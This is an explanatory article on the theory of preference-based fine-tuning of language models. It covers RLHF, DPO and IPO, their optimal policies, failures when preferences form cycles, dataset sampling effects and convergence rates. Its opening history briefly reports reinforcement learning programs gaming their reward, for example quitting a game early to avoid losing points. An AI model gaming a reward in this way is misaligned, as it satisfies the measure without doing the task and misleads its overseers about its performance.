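# Whether preference-based fine-tuning converges, and to what solution

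## How models are fine-tuned on preferences, and what it means for training to converge

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and usually after a round of supervised training on example answers. It makes use of the fact that people can often tell which of two replies to an open question is better even when they could not write the ideal reply themselves.

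Learning from preferences is older than chat assistants. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which designers traditionally wrote by hand. Programs often collected the reward without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that left a game early to avoid losing points. The survey traces the alternative, learning from comparisons between behaviours, to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, appeared roughly a decade later.

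Theorists describe a language model as a policy, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. Fine-tuning is a search for a better policy, and asking whether it converges means asking whether the search settles on a policy and, if so, which one.

### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model, called the reference policy, and stays close to it.

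For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together. They also kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

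To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training fits the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of these chances, so a raw score doesn't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) cautions that the judgements also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and real disagreement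 about values, all of which the formula treats as noise around one underlying score. Ouyang's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

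J(π) = (average reward of π's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to the reference policy.

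Ouyang and colleagues note that the comparison and policy steps can be repeated indefinitely, with labelers comparing answers from the newest policy and a new reward model being trained on those comparisons. Most of their own comparisons, though, came from the earlier, supervised models. Repeating the cycle changes the reward, and therefore the policy that training moves toward.

### The policy that maximises the objective

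For a fixed reward, a fixed reference policy and a positive β, exactly one policy maximises J, and there is a formula for it:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. If we call this policy π_opt, solve its formula for the reward and substitute the result into J, we get J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second lowers J unless π equals π_opt, so no policy does better than π_opt.

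Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy rarely gives the best one.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 43.9% | 7.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 36.2% | 26.8% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 19.9% | 66.0% |

For β = 0.5 the three products are 0.6 · e^0 = 0.60, 0.3 · e^2 ≈ 2.22 and 0.1 · e^4 ≈ 5.46. They sum to about 8.28, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. At β = 2 the answer with the highest reward remains the least likely of the three, which is the solution to the problem as posed, not a failure of training. Even at β = 0.5, always giving C is not optimal. That policy gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.5 · log 10 ≈ 1.15, so it scores 0.85, while the optimum scores 1.06. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches always giving C.

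A language model has too many possible answers to compute Z, so PPO moves toward the optimum by sampling answers and updating the model in small steps. The formula does not guarantee that PPO reaches the optimum. Objectives used in practice also differ from the one the formula solves. For example, the objective for OpenAI's InstructGPT models included an extra term that rewarded them for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, so the formula does not describe its optimum.

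### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to do without a separate reward model. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Now take a pair in which a person preferred answer w (the winner) to answer l (the loser), and put these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference r(w) − r(l) matters there. Both rewards contain the same β log Z, because Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels. What remains is a chance of preference written entirely in terms of the policy:

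P(w preferred to l) = σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is the negative logarithm of this quantity, averaged over the pairs in the data. In the table, at β = 0.5, answer C is 6.6 times as likely as under the reference policy, and A is about 8.3 times less likely. The logarithm of the product of these two factors is about 4, and multiplying it by β gives about 2, which matches the difference between the rewards of C and A.

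Each step of DPO pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO doesn't require sampling from the model during training. It has the same optimum as RLHF when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences exactly.

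In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a squared loss. The loss steers the gap between the two log-ratios towards a finite size instead of rewarding ever wider gaps. They proved that the loss has a single minimiser among policies that can give the same answers as the data.

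### When a majority has no consistent ranking

Every formula so far that contains a reward assumes that one score per answer can account for people's choices. This assumption can fail even if each person is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three annotators and three answers. From best to worst, the first annotator ranks the answers C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

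This loop of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist. No set of scores can reproduce it, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

In the better case, there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. It need not be the most common first choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates. Only six voters rank the Condorcet winner first, fewer than for either of two rivals, but majorities prefer her to those rivals by 13 to 8 and 11 to 10, and to the remaining candidate by 14 to 7.

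Where scores fail, one can use the raw comparison probabilities instead. *Structure from Strategic Interaction &amp; Uncertainty* (2026) puts them in a preference matrix, which gives the probability that a random annotator prefers each answer to each other answer. Two policies can then play a preference game, in which each proposes an answer and the one whose answer is preferred wins. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three annotators above, that policy gives the answers A, B and C a third of the time each.

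### Three meanings of convergence

In the weakest sense, training has converged when the loss stops falling, which any run's training log can show. A flat loss is weak evidence of anything else. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so if the probabilities of both answers in a pair fall by half, the loss on that pair stays the same even though the policy has changed a good deal. The loss can also get worse while the model improves. In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, the held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because longer training improved both the reward-model scores and the human ratings.

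In a stronger sense, training converges when the policy itself stops changing. One can check this by comparing the answer probabilities of successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). But a policy that has stopped changing may not have reached the optimum, because developers commonly shrink the updates as training goes on, and a policy will settle wherever it is if its updates shrink fast enough. Mathematical proofs are more useful here because they can identify the policy that training converges to and bound the distance to it after a given number of steps. However, they rely on idealised assumptions. For instance, the proof that Munos and colleagues give for their own algorithm treats the policy as a table with a separately adjustable probability for every answer, whereas in a neural network, changing one answer's probability shifts others.

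*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the duality gap to measure how far a policy is from the solution of the preference game. The gap is the highest score any opponent can get against the policy, minus the policy's own lowest score against any opponent. In the earlier example with three annotators, now with no KL penalty, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three, so its gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The equal mixture scores one half against every opponent, so its gap is zero.

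In games, the final policy and the average of all the policies from training can behave quite differently. Suppose a developer trains each new policy to beat the previous one, as judged by these three annotators. Starting from "always A", the best reply is "always C", then "always B", then "always A" again. Each new policy beats its predecessor 67% of the time, which would look like steady progress on a chart of win rates, but after three rounds the model is back where it began. The average over those rounds is the equal mixture, which is exactly the equilibrium. A theorem that training converges "on average" can therefore be true even if no single checkpoint comes near the solution. To use the average, a developer would have to keep the old checkpoints and pick one at random for each answer, and Munos and colleagues point out that this requires substantial memory for large language models.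 This is why researchers are interested in last-iterate convergence, the guarantee that the final policy approaches the solution.

In the strongest sense, training converges if it ends at the policy people would want. A proof about an algorithm can't establish this alone, because it assumes a reward or preference matrix without showing that it describes what people want. Measurements of real preferences can show how often majority preferences are cyclic, and so how often a single score can't represent them. Controlled experiments can go further by using a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of true human preferences. Experimenters can then check whether training moves towards the policy that scores highest under the gold model, but the results apply to people only to the extent that its scores match their preferences.

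The best evidence about a working model comes from new judgements by people who did not help produce its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. However, the new labelers came from the same vendors as the original ones, and the paper describes the training target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

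Voting rules can pick different winners even when everyone's rankings are fully known. In the 21-voter election, Condorcet's rule elects the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest. Borda's rule adds up the votes each candidate receives across all those contests and elects a different candidate, by 44 points to 38. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people still disagree about which of the two should win.

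## Proofs about the target: which policy minimises each objective

Suppose a developer has unlimited preference data and an optimiser that always minimises the loss. Nobody has either, but assuming both lets us study which policy minimises the loss separately from whether training reaches it. If that policy is poor, more data and better optimisation will only bring the model closer to it.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

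The case for DPO rests on the result that it has the same optimum as RLHF. This result requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward, that the data include every answer the language model could give, and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. RLHF also requires a reward model that can represent the true reward.

To see why these conditions are enough, take two answers, A and B, and let p be the share of people who prefer A. Let h be the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss:

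h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

A policy with this gap amounts to a prediction that a share σ(βh) of people will prefer A. Averaged over many judgements, the loss on the pair is

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(βh)).

The expected DPO loss on a pair is lowest where the prediction is correct, at σ(βh) = p. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, p equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), so the minimum is at h = (r(A) − r(B))/β, which is the gap in the RLHF optimum. The RLHF optimum has the right gap for every pair at once, so it minimises the total loss no matter how often each pair appears in the data. Azar and colleagues prove this equivalence as a special case of a more general objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss is strictly convex if one ignores changes that leave the policy the same, so it can't have a second minimum.

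The condition on the data matters because the loss contains no term for an answer that never appears in a pair. If people only compare A with B, minimising the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities but doesn't constrain the probability of a third answer, C. A policy that gives C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that gives it 99% of the time. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a good answer is missing from the comparisons, gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. In a neural network, the probability can still drift because answers share parameters, but no judgement of that answer guides the change. RLHF has a similar weakness, since the reward model has to estimate C's score from its resemblance to other answers.

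The data don't need to contain every possible pair, though. If they compare A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry model determines how A compares with C.

### Pairs that always go the same way

Solving σ(βh) = p for the gap gives h = log(p/(1 − p))/β, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. When everyone prefers A, the loss reduces to log(1 + e^(−βh)), which keeps falling as h increases and has no minimum. DPO can therefore always lower the loss by making B less likely relative to A. This is true for any positive β, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves on such a pair. This is Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO.

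They also object to the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures preferences. Moving from 99% agreement to 99.9% adds as much reward as moving from 50% to 91%. The objective therefore puts a lot of weight on making near-certain wins slightly more certain.

Unanimous preferences are common in recorded data, even though they may be rare among people. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and three people chosen at random judge the pair, all three will choose A about half the time. If a dataset has only one judgement per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous. The policy that minimises the loss on those records can then rule out an answer that a fifth of people prefer.

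A reward model trained on the same records should have the same problem, because only an infinite difference in score fits a unanimous pair perfectly. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. This is an explanation of common practice, not a theorem. On this account, some of RLHF's stability comes from fitting the data imperfectly. Stopping DPO early can have a similar effect.

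Chen and colleagues state that DPO has a unique optimum for any preference matrix, provided that every answer has some chance of being sampled. This can fail when one answer always beats another, because a strictly convex function can keep decreasing without reaching a minimum. However, a third answer can make the optimum finite again. Suppose A always beats B, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. A very large gap between A and B would imply either that B almost never beats C or that C almost never beats A, and the loss for that error would also be very large.

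IPO deals with the problem by replacing the reward with a win rate. Its objective is the policy's average chance of being preferred to an answer drawn from the data, minus β times the KL divergence. A win rate can't go above 1, so the optimum never multiplies the odds between two answers by more than e^(1/β), however strongly people agree. If A and B are the only answers, IPO's optimal gap is (p − 0.5)/β. The table shows how much each method multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B when β is 0.5.

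| Share of people who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| 80% | 16 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.66 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.72 |

IPO barely distinguishes a 99% majority from a unanimous one, which is sensible if the difference is noise, but it also responds weakly to an 80% majority. A developer can compensate by lowering β, but no choice of β makes IPO agree with RLHF and DPO on every pair, so its target differs from theirs even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

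### A reference policy that strongly favours the worse answer

The KL penalty can also keep the policy too close to the reference. In the RLHF optimum, the odds between two answers are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference policy gives the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, the better answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The better answer's odds are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, so the optimal policy still gives the worse answer about 13.5 times as often. The better answer becomes the more likely one only if β is below about 0.22.

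Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the data the way people do. That conclusion is too strong, because their proof takes a pair that the RLHF optimum ranks wrongly and shows that a policy with a wider gap has a lower DPO loss, which holds if every recorded judgement of the pair goes the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a reward gap of 1 means that 27% of judgements favour the lower-reward answer. When the loss includes those judgements, the policy that minimises it is the same 13.5-to-1 policy that RLHF reaches. The two methods reach different policies when the labels are one-sided, even with a well-behaved reference policy.

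The paper is still right that a falling DPO loss doesn't mean the model has come to prefer the better answer. With ordinary, noisy labels, the model may not prefer it even at the minimum. With one-sided labels, DPO would eventually put the better answer ahead, but progress slows on the way. The DPO gradient's weight on the pair starts at 0.5 and, in the example, drops to about 0.09 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

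As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization, which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that training has to raise the preferred answer's probability further relative to the rejected one's. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a baseline. With deliberately misaligned reference models, their method won between 24% and 28% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, while DPO won between 15% and 17%. With the ordinary model as the reference, the gap was much smaller, at 26.6% against 25.1%. The margin changes the target to a policy less tied to the reference, which is reasonable if the reference is bad, but it doesn't help training find the RLHF optimum.

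### A model that cannot represent the solution

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't represent every policy. The question is what DPO does when the model can't represent the RLHF optimum for the true reward.

Every policy π corresponds to an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO selects, among the implicit rewards the model can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the model can express the true reward. Otherwise, DPO has to trade off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights determine which reward it selects.

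They illustrate this with three answers, which we can call best, middle and worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, for an average reward of 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to these weights:

best: e^(−θ), middle: e^θ, worst: 1.

At θ = 0, the model matches the reference policy. A positive θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely, and a negative θ does the reverse, so no value of θ makes both more likely.

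Now suppose that nearly all the data compare the middle answer with the worst. People prefer the middle answer 73% of the time, and DPO adjusts θ until the policy's implied prediction is also 73%, which happens at θ = 1 when β = 1. The policy then gives the middle answer 67% of the time, the worst 24% and the best only 9%, and its average reward falls to about 0.85. If nearly all the data instead compare the best answer with the middle one, DPO moves to θ = −0.5. The best answer's probability rises to 51% and the average reward to about 1.20.

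So the same method, with the same preferences and starting point, can improve the policy or make it worse, depending on which pairs people judged. It follows from the loss that, if the other two pairs are equally common, the policy gets worse once comparisons of the middle option with the worst make up more than about 65% of the data.

This failure occurs even though the judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their number is unlimited, the reference policy gives every answer a good chance, and DPO reaches the true minimum of its loss. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way. Leaving the policy unchanged would earn the current average reward with no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on the objective must have at least that average reward. This guarantee depends on the reward being accurate, which is itself a strong assumption.

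The example proves that the failure is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens in models with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a variant they designed, AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. This fits the theory, although the extra numbers might also help for other reasons, such as compensating for noisy labels.

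In RLHF, the reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods under each combination of limits, still assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The comparison scores each final policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

If only the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO can miss it. Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO, which collects new comparisons between answers from the current policy, still does worse than RLHF. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO finds the optimal policy and RLHF can miss it. When both models are too limited and can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO sometimes outperforms both. If one model can express more rewards than the other, either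 method can perform better, even the one with the less expressive model.

DPO and RLHF both return the best available policy for some reward, which makes these results less surprising. That reward is the reward model's score in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. Which method does better therefore depends on which of these is closer to the true reward. Accuracy matters most on the answers that the resulting policy gives, which explains how online DPO can help.

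It is unclear which case is realistic. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, which suggests that the reward model is the weaker part. Shi and colleagues argue that limits on the policy are nevertheless more common, because a reward model only has to score a finished answer, while the optimal policy has to choose each word based on how good the rest of the answer is likely to be, which can be a much more complicated function. They tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and froze half of its layers to create a weak policy. The results agreed with the theory when only one of the two models was limited. When both were limited, a gap appeared that they attribute to the reward model being too weak. They acknowledge that these models are small.

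### Preferences that no set of scores can explain

The remaining condition is the Bradley-Terry model itself. A Condorcet cycle breaks it, but so do much milder disagreements. Imagine 100 annotators and three answers:

- 60 annotators rank them A, B, C;
- 30 rank them B, C, A;
- 10 rank them C, B, A.

A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. These preferences contain no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner, but no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce them. If 60% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model implies that about 93% prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

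IPO doesn't assume that scores exist, so its optimum is easy to write down for any preference matrix:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z.

Here w(y) is the average win rate of answer y against the answers sampled for comparison, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The formula has the same form as the one for RLHF, with the win rate in place of the reward. Unlike the reward, w(y) depends on the answers y is compared against, so the optimum depends on how the developer samples the data.

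With a uniform reference policy, the answer with the highest average win rate is also the most likely one. That answer is B if the data contain A, B and C equally often, but A if the proportions are 20%, 60% and 20%.

| Answer | Average win rate, equal sampling | Average win rate, 20/60/20 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56.7% | 58% |
| B | 60.0% | 56% |
| C | 33.3% | 24% |

B leads under equal sampling because it beats C by a large margin. A ranks first whenever C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, and B ranks first whenever C makes up more. People's opinions of A and B are the same in both cases, and the winner changes because of how often the sampler produces C, the least popular answer.

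DPO behaves in much the same way. When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, it can't match every pair, so it settles on a compromise. Chen and colleagues show that under this compromise, the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for each answer equals its real average win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so DPO's scores put the answers in the same order as IPO's win rates. In the example with equal sampling, the fitted scores imply that 54% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

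A reward model with no capacity limit would learn the same scores from the same pairs, so RLHF would have the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues note that the two optima coincide even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. But then no true reward exists for the shared optimal policy to maximise, and that policy may not favour the answer that wins every head-to-head vote.

When all answers are sampled equally often, ranking them by average win rate is the same as using Borda's rule. Across the head-to-head contests, A receives 60 + 60 = 120 votes, B receives 40 + 90 = 130, and C receives 40 + 10 = 50. Unequal sampling weights this count, so contests against answers that are sampled more often matter more.

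One can defend B as a sensible compromise between groups that want different things, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40 of them rank A last. One can also defend A, since a majority prefers it to B and a third option nobody is proposing to use shouldn't override that preference. In preference-based fine-tuning, the mix of answers in the dataset may determine the result without the developer ever deliberately choosing between A and B.

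This matters whenever annotators belong to groups with different tastes, because a preference matrix pools everyone's judgements. For the 100 annotators above, it records that 40% prefer B to A, but not that the same 40% also prefer C to A. A large minority's intense dislike of an answer is therefore hard to distinguish from widespread mild doubt about it.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which IPO fails to put the Condorcet winner on top. They also prove that a developer can avoid this failure by adapting the sampling to the preferences. If nearly all the sampled answers are the Condorcet winner, its average win rate is about 50%, because it mostly faces itself, and every other answer's is below 50%, because it mostly faces the winner and loses more often than not. However, the developer has to know the winner, or have a good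 estimate of it, before collecting the data. Chen and colleagues leave the problem of estimating it to future work.

Getting the whole ranking right is harder still. For some preferences with a consistent majority ranking, IPO can place the best answer anywhere except last, depending on the sampling distribution. For others, no sampling distribution that includes every answer gives IPO the correct order. However, IPO never reverses the majority's order, whatever the sampling, if the preferences satisfy strong transitivity. This property requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A's margin over C is at least as large as both A's margin over B and B's margin over C. All preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model have this property. The example with 100 annotators lacks it, because A gets only 60% against C while B gets 90% against C.

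### How small values of β remove variety

β affects how much more likely the top answer is than the others. The next table gives IPO's optimal policy for the 100 annotators, with equal sampling and a uniform reference policy.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.1% | 39.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 96.6% | under 0.1% |

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates all its probability on the single answer with the highest average win rate, even if its lead is tiny. Under the 20/60/20 sampling, A leads B by only two percentage points, yet at β = 0.01 the optimal policy gives A 88% of the time. Switching to this sampling at the same β would change a model that nearly always answers B into one that usually answers A.

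RLHF and DPO have the same tendency, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward is accurate. Suppose there are two answers, 51% of people prefer the first, and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives the first answer 51% of the time, matching the split in opinion. At β = 0.1 it does so 60% of the time, and at β = 0.01, 98%. Without the KL penalty, maximising average reward would mean always giving the first answer. If people's disagreements reflect real differences in what they want, the optimum for a small β is a bad summary of their preferences.

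With IPO, sampling also affects the amount of collapse. Suppose the reference policy gives two good answers equal probability, 73% of people prefer the first, and both practically always beat a large number of bad answers. If 90% of the sampled answers are bad, both good answers win nearly all their comparisons, and their average win rates differ by only about 2 points. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then makes the first answer about 1.3 times as likely as the second. If only 10% of the sampled answers are bad, the difference grows to about 21 points and the first answer becomes 8 times as likely.

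Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly transitive preferences. If two answers' win rates meet an extra condition, shifting the sampling towards higher-ranked answers always widens the gap between those two. They show that the condition holds among the top answers when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the top answers are moderately far apart in quality, and all of them clearly beat a long tail of poor answers. DPO's optimum, by contrast, wouldn't move in the two-answer example, because under the Bradley-Terry model it doesn't depend on the sampling. But it would be far more extreme, with the first answer about 22,000 times as likely as the second at the same β.

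A better model produces fewer bad answers, so sampling comparisons from a well-trained model shifts the data in the direction that makes IPO's optimum more concentrated. This happens within a single round of training, before the resulting policy can influence the next round's data.

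## Proofs about reaching the target: rates, data coverage and sampling

DPO and RLHF have the same target if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy can represent the optimum, and the comparisons link all the answers together. Under these conditions, the choice of pairs to judge doesn't change the target, but it does affect how many training steps and judgements it takes to reach it.

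### Linear and quadratic convergence

Convergence is linear if each step cuts the error by at least a fixed proportion. Despite the name, the error then shrinks exponentially. Convergence is quadratic if the new error is at most proportional to the square of the old one, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves both kinds of rate for DPO in a simple setting. The policy has a separate adjustable number for every answer, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts at the reference policy. Every gradient is exact, as if each pair had unlimited judgements. The error is the largest difference, over all pairs, between the true reward gap and the gap the policy implies. The table gives the proved upper limits on this error for three ways of sampling pairs.

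| Step | Uniform sampling | Mixed sampling, true rewards known | Mixed sampling, rewards estimated from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

Uniform sampling, which picks both answers at random from all possible answers, is slower because no single learning rate suits every pair. DPO learns from the difference between the share of people who prefer an answer and the share that the policy predicts. If two answers are evenly matched, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap changes the predicted share by 2.5 percentage points, but if the true gap is 1, the same error changes it by only about 2 points. Training therefore corrects some pairs faster than others.

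The mixed samplers compensate by giving more weight to pairs with a larger reward gap, about 27% more for a gap of 1 than for a gap of 0. With the right learning rate, the error left after a single step is then proportional to the square of the error before it. Developers don't know the true rewards, but the version that estimates them from the current policy converges only slightly more slowly. The paper also proves that uniform sampling can't guarantee better than linear convergence at any learning rate up to twice the one used here.

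The quadratic rate requires exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the paper proves only linear convergence for the mixed samplers, and only until the error reaches the scale of the noise. This second result is more relevant because real judgements are noisy.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also finds an advantage in sampling pairs with large reward gaps, as long as the current policy already ranks them correctly. Its evidence is weaker because it compares two upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove faster training. The bounds also apply only to the smallest gradient seen during training, which can be tiny while the policy is still far from the optimum.

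### The graph of compared answers

A real dataset contains only a small fraction of the possible pairs of answers. These pairs form a graph in which each answer is a point and a line joins any two answers that have been compared. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO* (2025) proves that gradient descent on a finite dataset converges linearly, at a rate that depends on this graph.

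The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the model's internal representations of prompts and answers. This setup is closer to a language model than a table is, because changing the probability of one answer also changes those of similar answers. The bound depends on how evenly the prompt representations spread over different directions, on the largest number of comparisons involving any one answer, and on the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if only a few lines connect its parts. Under these assumptions, the learned reward gaps also converge to the true ones.

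The shape of the graph can matter as much as the number of pairs. One example has ten almost evenly matched answers, a tabular policy already close to the optimum, and a learning rate set by the steepest direction of the loss. If people compare the answers in a chain, first with second, second with third and so on, gradient descent needs about 180 steps to reduce the slowest-shrinking error by a factor of 100. If they compare one answer with each of the other nine, it needs about 44. Both designs use nine pairs, but the chain links the first and last answers only through the eight others. If people compare all 45 pairs, one step is enough to a first approximation.

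When a developer picks pairs at random, the sampled graph may be less well connected than the design intended. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the number of judgements needed to rule this out is inversely proportional to the design's connectivity. Poorly connected designs therefore need more data, in addition to being slow to train on.

### How many judgements DPO and RLHF need

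Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods as the number of judgements, n, grows. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features. The policy is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of each answer's probability is a weighted sum of d_P features plus a constant. If both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly, the shortfall in average reward is of the order of

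RLHF: √(d_R / n), DPO: d_P / (βn).

These formulas leave out constants, factors for how well the data cover the features, and a term that both methods share because the KL penalty keeps them from maximising reward alone. With 100 features of each kind, 10,000 judgements and β = 0.1, both formulas give 0.1. With 40,000 judgements, RLHF's figure falls to 0.05 and DPO's to 0.025. But with 10,000 judgements and β = 0.01, DPO's figure is 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. RLHF also has an advantage if the reward needs far fewer features than the policy.

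Nika and colleagues also bound the error that remains after a limited number of training steps. For DPO trained by gradient descent, the error after t steps is of the order of (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With n = 10,000 judgements and β = 0.1, the error takes about 460,000 steps to fall by a factor of 100. For the same reduction, fitting RLHF's reward model takes about 46,000 steps, and training the policy then takes only about five. These are worst-case figures, and the one for the policy depends on using natural policy gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that this method is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

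### Why policy gradients can stall

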